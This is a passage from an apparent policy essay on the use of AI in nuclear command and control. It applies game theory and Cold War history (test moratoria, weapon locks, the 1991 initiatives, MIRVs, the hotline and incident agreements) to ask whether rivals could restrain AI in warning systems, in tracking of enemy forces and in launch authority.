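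O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the new Russian weapons change much less than this. Over a long distance, the hypersonic glider Avangard is slower than an ordinary ICBM, so it gives leaders more warning. The nuclear torpedo Poseidon could hit a coastal city but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could hit Washington with little warning, but they have been able to for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia is building these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

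O'Brien also thinks the job is unsuited to software. A Go program has the exact position of every piece, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false data to sensors, and a conventional war might destroy some of them. A system that reacted to every gap in the data could launch by mistake, and one tolerant enough to ignore the gaps would be no better than the people it replaced. He would rather give the President more time, with mobile command posts and an Air Force One that can refuel in the air, or give submarine captains letters of last resort.

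Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, also wanted to remove the time pressure rather than speed up the response. He proposed a delayed-response option because a President forced to decide within minutes might fail to answer a real attack or might respond to a false alarm.

O'Brien's argument is the stronger one. He accepts that a missile from a nearby submarine might kill the President, but a faster decision is only one way to address that danger. American submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later if someone with authority survived to order it. The case for an automatic system is stronger in Russia than in the United States, a contrast ChinaTalk also drew when introducing its discussion.

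### Warning and advice

States have little reason to give up AI altogether in software that assesses warnings or advises leaders, since both sides gain from fewer false alarms. O'Brien gives an example of what AI could do for intelligence. In 1962 American cameras photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a nuclear warhead storage site in northern Russia, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis, during which American commanders had planned to bomb and invade the island.

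Rivals might both want to avoid adopting AI in haste. The table compares rushed adoption with careful adoption, which allows long testing and time for human checks.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **State is careful** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **State rushes** | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Nuclear-armed states are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. A state with a careful rival expects fewer surprises, so it has time to test its software. But if its rival rushes, it expects faster moves and more mistakes, and may feel it must keep up even if its own software isn't ready.

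Each state's incentive to show restraint depends on what the software does. If it makes warning more sensitive but causes more false alarms, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, as with Schelling's alarm settings. If a conventional war is under way and faster targeting wins battles, a state may also gain by rushing, even against a careful rival. But if tests show that rushed software gives advice too inconsistent to use, each state should be careful for its own sake.

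American plans make it harder to separate careful adoption of AI in NC3 from the race for speed in conventional war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI would organise and analyse the information so that commanders could decide faster. One of the programme's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the network. Software that the Pentagon adopted for conventional war could therefore also inform nuclear decisions, even if it would have failed a stricter test for nuclear use.

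### Tracking a rival's forces and entering its networks

AI that finds hidden missiles is useful to its owner because it threatens the other side.

| | Rival does not track | Rival tracks |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not track** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **State tracks** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

With these rankings, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would be safer if neither could find the other's forces, but each would prefer to be the only one that could. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports the view that both lose from a race, and lists damage to mutual deterrence among the reasons not to race towards advanced AI.

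A state with a technical lead, however, may prefer racing over mutual restraint if it expects to track nuclear forces better than its rival can. The next table lists the leading state's rank first.

| | Weaker rival does not track | Weaker rival tracks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader does not track** | 3, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **Leader tracks** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

In this case, the weaker state would accept a simple mutual ban, but the leader would not, because the ban would replace its second-ranked outcome with its third-ranked one.

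The leading state may be wrong about its own interests. Suppose a nuclear war would do it 100 units of damage and the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, so the expected damage is 1 unit a year. Tracking that lets it destroy some of the rival's missiles might cut the damage from a war to 80 units. If tracking also made the rival nervous enough to raise the chance of war above 1.25 per cent a year, the leading state would be worse off. As Press (2020) notes, a country that fears for its arsenal may put its forces on higher alert, which can raise the risk of accidental nuclear war. Governments cannot measure these probabilities, so officials who value damage limitation and officials who fear a nervous rival can both defend their positions.

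Breaking into a rival's command network raises similar problems. *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Jones, 2019) says that preventing a country from using its nuclear forces could limit the damage from an imminent attack, but the target may treat the attempt as hostile and respond with conventional or nuclear weapons. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argues that cyber operations against nuclear command systems weaken deterrence and make war more likely.

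Secrecy makes such operations especially dangerous. An intruder that can block a rival's launch orders has to hide that ability, or the rival will repair the network. Suppose the intrusion lowers the intruder's threshold for striking from 75 to 50 per cent. The rival still believes the threshold is 75 per cent, and may take risks in a crisis that it would avoid if it knew the real figure.

Some spying on command networks may benefit both sides. An intruder who only reads messages could learn that no attack is coming, as Rainer Rupp said he did at NATO headquarters in 1983. But a state that discovers an intruder in its nuclear network usually cannot tell whether the intruder is there to read messages or to sabotage the network.

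Good defences could make a ban on tracking easier to accept. If MacDonald is right that simple countermeasures can protect missile trucks, tracking them is less useful, and a leader gives up little by limiting it.

### What each nuclear power wants

The United States has the clearest reason to resist limits on tracking, because it expects to win the AI race. Mennesson and Harjani note in an RSIS commentary that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to win that race through deregulation and technological leadership, and does not discuss nuclear command. They think it unrealistic to expect Washington and Beijing to limit AI in NC3 while relations are so poor.

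Better tracking threatens China more than the United States because China has fewer weapons to lose. Mennesson and Harjani put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in October 2025, against roughly 3,700 for the United States. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of each would leave China with 60 and the United States with 370. That gives Beijing a strong interest in limits on tracking, but also a reason to hide its forces and say little about how it protects them. China also wants better warning, according to a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, reproduced in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) from ORF, an Indian think tank. ORF adds that Chinese experts have warned against trusting such systems too much.

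China has also been wary of rules that Washington proposes. In November 2023 the Biden administration hoped for an agreement, or at least formal talks, on AI in nuclear command, and got neither. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so it had no concession to offer. China may also have thought less of the proposal because an adversary made it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation.

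A year later, Xi did endorse a statement with Biden, but it was simpler than the earlier American pledge. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the pledge had also covered actions that inform a President's decision. This fits the classification, since China agreed to the part that required it to give up the least. However, a single case is weak evidence, and the extra year of diplomacy may have mattered more.

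Fear of a US first strike led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, and it remains among Russia's motives. Nearly all the Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon study said they had believed the United States was preparing for such a strike. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Vladimir Putin had told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today." In an interview translated in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said that Perimeter had been modernised and that Russia would have to plan to strike first if the United States put missiles in Europe. Even an officer who trusts Perimeter may therefore be unwilling to wait for an attack before launching.

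Britain and France face less pressure to automate. Both have joined the United States in promising human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain's letters of last resort give it a way to retaliate if its government is destroyed. Yet both voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command in December 2025, as did the United States, Russia and North Korea. ORF believes the major nuclear powers wanted to avoid commitments that might constrain them later. A state can therefore be willing to limit its own use of AI while opposing rules set by others.

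ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, because political leaders keep tight control of the weapons and the country's military AI is at an early stage. But ORF says India, with two nuclear-armed neighbours, must avoid "doctrinal rigidity" and should make its command network more resilient. Much less is public about Pakistan's views. Pakistan would have little warning of Indian missiles, which gives it as much reason to want India to hold those missiles back as to want faster software. North Korea has a stronger motive for automatic or delegated retaliation than the Soviet Union had, because its arsenal is small and enemies could target its leadership.

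Governments do not always choose military technology for strategic reasons. The Pentagon study found that the Soviet arms industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and that industry officials opposed cuts to avoid unemployment. American analysts mistook some of this for aggressive intent, although the study's sponsor, Andrew Marshall, was not entirely convinced. A rival could likewise mistake AI contractors' sales for a government's war plans. Mennesson and Harjani also question how much influence Chinese nuclear scientists, who have argued for restraint in the past, still have now that Xi has centralised power.

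### Whether restraint helps a less scrupulous rival

Lowther and McGiffin write that Russia and China do not share the moral dilemmas that trouble Americans. If they are right, a state that holds back may give its rival an advantage. How serious this is depends on what the state gives up.

Any advantage a rival gained from automating launch authority would have to come from frightening people. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that scholars have suggested that hair-trigger alert and a leader's apparent madness could make a nuclear threat more believable. An automatic system might do the same, since nobody could lose their nerve at the last moment. But copying it would be a poor response. If one driver in a game of chicken throws away his steering wheel, the other should keep his so that he can still swerve.

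A state that is careful about using AI for warning and advice risks being slower than its rival. It can offset some of that risk by protecting its communications and forces, which reduces its need for speed and doesn't depend on the rival's good faith. ORF recommends the same approach for India.

The objection is hardest to answer for tracking. If the United States alone stopped searching satellite images for missile trucks, it would lose information that might save American cities. China could not be sure that the search had stopped, so it would probably keep its forces just as ready to launch, and the United States would gain nothing in return.

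## How rivals have restrained themselves without a signed agreement

Tacit restraint depends heavily on what each side can see of the other. Nuclear powers have tried it several times, with mixed results.

### Lines, reciprocity and first moves

Rivals without a signed agreement need a limit that each would think of separately. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They chose the booth only because each expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such solutions focal points. He thought the same reasoning helped explain why armies in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" is an obvious limit that doesn't require rivals to settle how much gas is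 allowed, where or against whom.

Rivals need a reason to respect even an obvious limit. Repeated dealings can give them one, as Jervis argued about the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described tournaments in which computer programs played that game against each other many times. The winner, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Each player scored 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater scored 5 and the other scored 0.

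These scores can show how quickly cheating has to come to light. Let w be the chance that the relationship continues for another round. Suppose a cheater escapes notice for d rounds, after which cooperation ends for good. The cheater gets 5 points a round at first and 1 a round afterwards, while honesty brings a steady 3. Honesty pays better if 3 > 5(1 − w^d) + w^d, which simplifies to

**w^d > 1/2**

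If each round is a year and the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, cheating is unprofitable only if the rival discovers it within six years. If the chance is 70 per cent, the rival must discover it within one year.

One side also has to move first, and the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for doing so in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under this method, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a state announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule, and invites a response without demanding one. It continues taking steps for a while even if the rival does nothing, takes larger ones if the rival responds, and always keeps its ability to retaliate. In June 1963 President John Kennedy made a move of this kind when he said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as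 others did not. A treaty followed within two months, although the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides other reasons to want one.

All of this assumes that each side reads the other correctly. George Downs and David Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990) examines what happens when one side misreads the other. Tit for tat copes badly with errors. If one player mistakes a cooperative move for cheating and retaliates, the other retaliates in response, and the two can keep alternating. In the long run, two such players who occasionally misread each other cooperate only half the time, and their average score falls from 3 to 2.25. A state can avoid this by ignoring small or doubtful breaches, but that lets its rival cheat a little. Schelling found the same choice in warning systems, between missing a real attack and reacting to a false one. Governments make the choice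 harder because, as Perkovich (2026) observes, they tend to be deliberately ambiguous in what they say and do about nuclear weapons.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The timing irritated President Dwight Eisenhower, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023), a study of American and Soviet nuclear cooperation. But his advisers thought that insisting on tests made the United States look militaristic abroad. Eisenhower went ahead with the American series, added tests to it, and in August offered to stop testing from 31 October.

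Both sides then tested as much as they could before the moratorium began. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and two more on 1 and 3 November, after testing was due to stop. Eisenhower chose to overlook those two. If he had followed a strict tit-for-tat strategy, he would have resumed testing, and the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

The nuclear testing moratorium that began in 1958 lasted almost three years. Its formal term ended in December 1959, when Eisenhower said that the United States was free to test but would continue to abstain. The Soviet Union had already made a similar statement. From then on, the halt depended on each side watching whether the other tested.

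The problem was detecting underground tests. In 1958 American scientists expected seismographs to detect underground explosions of 5 kilotons or more, but the last American tests before the halt suggested that the real threshold was about 20 kilotons, more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States therefore wanted many more inspections on Soviet territory. At the Vienna summit in June 1961, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would accept no more than three a year.

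American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to have tested nuclear weapons in secret, since exposure would have been too embarrassing. Officials in Washington were still worried. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff argued that the strongest military reason to resume testing was the growing risk that the Soviets would cheat in future. After the Vienna summit, where Khrushchev renewed his threats over Berlin, Kennedy's administration began to look for a way to end the moratorium and put the blame on Moscow. But the Soviets resumed first, announcing new tests on 30 August and setting off a bomb two days later. The Americans followed on 15 September.

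McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation lasts when neither side expects it to shift the balance between them, leaders are thinking years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. All three conditions weakened after 1958. His evidence comes mainly from American documents, so it explains Washington's loss of interest better than Moscow's decision to break the moratorium. His evidence does show that suspicion can undermine restraint even when a state's own intelligence agencies doubt that its rival has cheated.

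A later halt in nuclear testing has lasted much longer. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) lists the last full-scale tests of the five oldest nuclear powers: Russia in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. All five have signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but it has never entered into force.

The disputes are now about very small explosions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* describes American claims that Russian and Chinese activities were inconsistent with a ban on any nuclear yield. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report*, a commentary from a conservative American think tank, notes that a US government report called each state's definition of its moratorium unclear. Eisenhower faced the same difficulty during the first halt, when he approved experiments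 with a nuclear yield below one pound of TNT. A full-scale explosion is a much better focal point than a tiny one, because everyone knows what it is and seismographs around the world can detect it. Suspicion persists even so, and in October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes.

### Letting Moscow learn about weapon locks

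In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, because a Soviet officer acting without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan.

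The United States asked for no promise in return for its disclosure and had no way to check what the Soviet Union did with the idea. The Soviet Union came to control its missiles with codes and blocking devices, and activating Perimeter began with the general staff sending out part of the unlock codes. The public record does not show how much the American disclosure contributed, and Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop officers from firing without permission.

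Because of that common interest, the disclosure carried little risk. A lock on a Soviet weapon also protected Americans, and a general description of how a lock worked did not help anyone break one. The same may not be true of more advanced devices. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust because each side risks exposing secrets. By this reasoning, a state could safely tell a rival that two officers must approve every launch order, but it would be much less willing to explain how its warning software distinguishes a missile from a decoy.

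### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The largest case of reciprocal restraint began on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, remove all tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made largely matching promises eight days later. Boris Yeltsin repeated them for Russia in January 1992, with a somewhat deeper cut in air-launched weapons. Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* describes these pledges as "reciprocal unilateral commitments", which were politically but not legally binding and which nobody could verify.

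Bush's announcement resembled Osgood's method, but with a much larger first step. He also had reasons beyond reducing tension. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that his advisers feared the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons as it broke up, and wanted to avoid slow negotiations. The Soviet leadership shared this fear. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, had already tried to seize nuclear weapons. Each government had good reasons to withdraw these weapons even if the other did not, and Bush's offer made it easier for Gorbachev to do so quickly.

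Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with reducing the number of tactical nuclear weapons by at least 25,000, more than any treaty has achieved. They cite an unofficial estimate that the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 such weapons in 1991, and put Russia's stockpile in the early 2000s at about 5,000, including weapons awaiting dismantlement.

Nobody can confirm these figures because the presidents promised percentage cuts without saying how many weapons they were starting from. In 2004 Russia said it had reduced its Soviet stockpile by 75 per cent. That would leave 5,500 weapons if it began with 22,000, but only 3,750 if it began with 15,000. A Russian general said in 2007 that the original promises amounted to a cut of only 64 per cent.

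The two governments also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would put some weapons in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the bases where missiles, ships and aircraft were kept. The Russians thought it meant any site run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons, and some of those sites are on naval bases. Either side could therefore believe it was keeping its word while the other was not. Negotiators might have settled this in 1991, when Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready and the Soviet Union soon collapsed.

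Politics later affected Russia's statements about the initiatives more than its actions. In late 2004 Moscow declared that they had been a goodwill gesture and that it was no longer bound by them, but it apparently went on dismantling weapons and probably finished two or three years later. In 2018 its foreign ministry said that the initiatives remained "fully relevant". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a 2022 US government report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, whereas the Heritage Foundation had earlier accused it of violating them. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, which covers 1984 to 2020, describes a worsening Russian record across arms control as a whole. Without agreed starting figures or inspections, outsiders are unlikely to be able to establish whether Russia kept to the initiatives.

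Later attempts to repeat the 1991 initiatives were less successful. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed cutting strategic weapons without a formal agreement. President Vladimir Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and the two countries signed a very short one. In 2013 President Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration that would lower the limit on deployed strategic warheads by about a third, to 1,000. Moscow refused to discuss it separately from missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Parallel statements worked in 1991 because both sides already wanted to get rid of the weapons, but such statements could not make an unwilling government want to do so.

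### Why nobody stopped multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s the United States developed missiles that could each send several warheads, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), to different targets. Both superpowers eventually acquired MIRVs, which made both more vulnerable.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker needs 2,000 missiles, twice as many as it has. With three warheads on each missile it needs 667, and with ten it needs 200 and can keep the other 800 in reserve. Putting more warheads on each missile therefore makes it much more attractive to strike first, or to fire early for fear of being struck.

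The United States began flight-testing missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in August 1968. The testing stage offered the clearest opportunity to stop, because each country could observe the other's flight tests from a distance but could not use satellites to count the warheads inside a missile. Washington justified the programme partly as a response to the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, which several warheads could overwhelm. Soviet leaders saw the tests as an attempt to gain a lead. In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual suspension, but the administration continued the programme.

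When the two governments discussed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles that spring, each proposed terms that suited itself. The Americans wanted to require inspections on Soviet soil and prohibit further testing, which would have stopped the Soviets before they learned to build the missiles. The Soviets wanted to prohibit production and deployment but allow testing, which would have let them catch up. The United States deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles that year, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. By then, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had removed much of the original reason for the weapons, but neither side gave them up.

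Restraint failed here because the United States expected to benefit from its lead, and the Soviet Union would not accept a halt that preserved it. A country ahead in AI might refuse to limit tracking for much the same reason. The American advantage lasted about five years, after which American silos faced the same threat.

### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a moral norm is part of the reason. In her account, leaders came to see nuclear weapons as abhorrent and unlike any other weapon, so using them stopped being a serious option. Her best evidence comes from US wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War. In the early 1950s, officials in the Eisenhower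 administration complained that public feeling stopped them from treating nuclear weapons like other arms, which suggests that the norm constrained even people who did not share it.

The rival explanation is deterrence. A country that uses nuclear weapons against another nuclear power can expect retaliation, so no moral norm is needed to explain its restraint. Deterrence can also explain restraint in wars against weaker enemies, because those enemies may have powerful allies. An American nuclear strike might have brought the Soviet Union into the Korean War, which China had already joined, or brought either country into the Vietnam War. Nuclear weapons were also often of little military use in those wars, and leaders worried about setting a precedent that others might follow. Deterrence explains the Gulf War less well, since Iraq had no nuclear ally willing to fight for it. But the United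 States could win that war easily without nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by not using them.

Opinion research suggests that the nuclear taboo is weaker among the public than Tannenwald's account might imply. In a survey experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it spared 20,000 American soldiers. Answering a survey is much easier than ordering a strike, and presidents may feel the norm more strongly than voters do.

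The 81 years without nuclear use do not settle the matter either. Even with a 1 per cent chance of use every year, a run that long would have been 44 per cent likely. Both explanations are probably partly true, and they support each other. Fear of escalation gave leaders a reason to stop at the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, and each decade without nuclear use made the line more obvious. Schelling considered it a focal point for this reason, even though the smallest nuclear weapons are not much more powerful than the largest conventional ones. A leader who crossed the line would also know that the world would find out within hours.

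### What a limit on software would have to live up to

Restraint has lasted where both sides recognised a simple limit, could see whether the other broke it, and had little to gain by breaking it. The weapon locks and the 1991 initiatives suggest that restraint can last with little monitoring if each state would hold back anyway. The table applies these conditions to limits on software used in nuclear command and in finding a rival's forces.

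| Limit | Is the line simple? | Could a rival see a breach? | What would a breach gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software with authority to launch | Yes, if a person must give every launch order | Hardly ever | Little for a state sure of retaliating; more for one that fears losing its leaders |
| No AI in warning or advice | No, since these systems are already partly automated | No | Speed, and perhaps fewer false alarms |
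| No AI that tracks missiles and submarines | No, since the same software finds conventional targets | Satellites and drones, but not the analysis | A great deal for the state in the lead |

A ban on giving AI launch authority is the most promising of these rules. The requirement that a person decide is as simple as the rule against using gas, and most states have little reason to break it. Like the weapon locks, it lets a state gain from its rival's restraint without giving up anything it wants. But a breach might stay hidden until the system was used. By the formula above, even a relationship with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year cannot deter cheating that stays hidden for seven years. The ban would therefore last only among states that do not want to break it, and the Soviet fear of decapitation shows that a state can later come to want to.

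Software also lacks the visible stage that gave rivals a chance to stop multiple-warhead missiles, because engineers can test a program in a closed room and install it overnight. Even physical weapons are hard to monitor from outside. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with New START's warhead limit during 2022 because inspections had stopped, even though Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The treaty expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes, so no treaty now requires restraint on those numbers.

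The number of countries matters too. The United States and the Soviet Union dominated all four cases of attempted restraint, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. India might see a Chinese precaution against the United States as a threat and respond in a way that alarms Pakistan.

A tacit limit on AI in warning and advice would meet almost none of the conditions. Each government would have to take its rivals' word about programs it could not see, and each might understand the rule differently. In 1961 American officials lost faith in a much clearer rule without proof that the other side had broken it.

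## Agreements made to prevent war by mistake

A signed agreement can specify details that a tacit understanding leaves vague, such as whom to tell about a missile test and how far ahead. Starting in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a series of agreements that helped each side tell a harmless event from the start of an attack, without limiting any weapons. These agreements mainly affect how likely a state thinks an attack is, and hardly change the threshold at which it would strike first.

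### Talking in a crisis

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to deliver. Both governments had already included a direct link in their rival disarmament plans at the United Nations. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, the two governments then took the idea out of the stalled disarmament talks and agreed on it directly with each other. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) created the hotline "for use in time of emergency", and each government promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link carried text instead of speech, which gave both sides time to translate and think.

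The United States and the Soviet Union first used their hotline in 1967, during the Six-Day War, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers launched aircraft. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to the ship's aid. Soviet officers watching the carriers might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

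In 1983 a group led by two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres that the US and Soviet governments agreed to in 1987 have a narrower role. They exchange routine notices over a dedicated link and do not manage crises. Regular use is still valuable because it shows staff that the channel works and what a normal message looks like. In 2013 the US and Russia decided to use the centres to exchange information about cyber incidents too, but they suspended their working group on cyber issues after the Ukraine crisis began.

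### Giving notice

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the Accident Measures Agreement, requires each side to notify the other in several situations:

- Under Article 2, a state must report an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
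- Under Article 3, a state must report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities".
- Under Article 4, a state must announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction.

The duties in Articles 2 and 3 apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the state that detects the event has to judge whether it could.

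Article 3 bears most directly on NC3. Its wording seems to cover tampering with the data reaching an AI warning system, but it only requires the victim to report interference and doesn't forbid it. The victim has to notice the interference first, which may be difficult if someone has corrupted a classifier's training data. It must also admit to the most likely culprit that its warning system may not be working, and a state that fears a first strike will be least willing to do that when the information would be most useful.

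It is also unclear whether the Accident Measures Agreement covers false alarms. The agreement had been in force for eight years when the United States had a false alarm in November 1979, in which the sensors had detected nothing. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who had apparently learned of the alarm from the press, sent President Jimmy Carter a message of complaint.

In 1988 the two governments extended advance notice to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. According to Alberque and colleagues, the launching country must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new message. A 1989 agreement added 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year. That requirement probably would not have covered Able Archer 83,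 which NATO ran mainly for headquarters staff.

Bayes' rule shows how launch notices can reduce or increase fear. Suppose an officer sees a single missile rise and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is an attack. Suppose also that one attacker in ten would send a false notice as cover. The officer then checks whether anyone announced the launch.

| Share of harmless launches that states announce | Chance of attack if there was a notice | Chance of attack if there was no notice |
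|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 70% |

Advance notice of a missile test reassures other states, but the more reliably states announce their tests, the more alarming an unannounced launch becomes. States therefore need a quick way to ask about a missing notice. Notices also need to reach radar operators, which Norway's failed to do in 1995.

### Rules for forces at close quarters

By the late 1960s Soviet warships were pushing against American ones and shining lights at their bridges to blind the crews, and the Americans did similar things. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the American carrier *Essex* off Norway. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement forbids each navy to simulate attacks on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. It also gives captains signals for dangerous situations.

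Naval officers negotiated much of the agreement, and officers from the two navies have met every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014 to review incidents. Alberque and colleagues think the agreement's distance from politics may explain why it has lasted.

The 1989 Dangerous Military Activities Agreement extended the approach to other forces. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, from Stanford University, notes that military officers headed the negotiations for the first time. The agreement covers troops or aircraft that stray across a border, hazardous lasers, disruption in zones both sides have marked for special caution, and interference with command and control networks.

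The United Nations Treaty Series (1990) defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems through which a state controls its forces. Each side must prevent its own forces from interfering "in a manner which could cause harm to personnel or damage to equipment". According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a side that detects interference may tell the other, and if the other finds that it is the cause, it must act quickly to stop.

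This is stronger than the 1971 clause because it puts a duty on whoever causes the interference, without requiring anyone to judge whether nuclear war is likely. But the agreement applies only in peacetime and to forces operating near each other, and officials said it covered only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. It fits a ship whose radio equipment jams a neighbour's by mistake, but is poorly suited to an intruder who works from another continent or feeds false data to warning software without interrupting anything.

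Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests that the United States and Russia could use the clause as a guide to preventing cyber incidents. They would have to drop the condition that the forces are close together and extend the clause to deliberate acts. The second change is harder because both governments break into foreign networks and value what they find.

### Protecting each other's satellites

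In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which are the satellites, radars and other equipment a state uses to check compliance from outside the other's territory. Each also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment. When a government can count its rival's missile silos, it has less reason to prepare for more than actually exist.

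The promise protected satellites only while they were checking compliance with the treaty. It didn't mention satellites that warn of attack, although a state could argue that these also helped with verification. The promise also lasted only as long as the treaties did. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a similar clause in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired with that treaty in February 2026.

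AI may make such a clause harder to renew. The satellite images a state uses to count missile trucks can also be used to train and run software that locates them. In 1972 a state gave up little by leaving its rival's satellites alone, because they mostly photographed fixed silos. A state that now depends on mobile missiles might want to keep the option of blinding the satellites in a crisis.

### The promise to stop targeting each other

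In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at targets. They said the two countries would stop operating nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

Neither side could check this promise, because a missile's target is a set of numbers in a computer, and a missile aimed at Moscow looks the same from outside as one aimed at the ocean. An inspector allowed to read the computer would see some of the owner's most secret data, but would learn only what the computer contained at that moment. The promise also could not be relied on in a crisis, because both countries kept their war plans and crews could reload the old targets within minutes. Making the change slow to reverse would have required physical steps, such as removing warheads or guidance parts, which neither president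 had offered.

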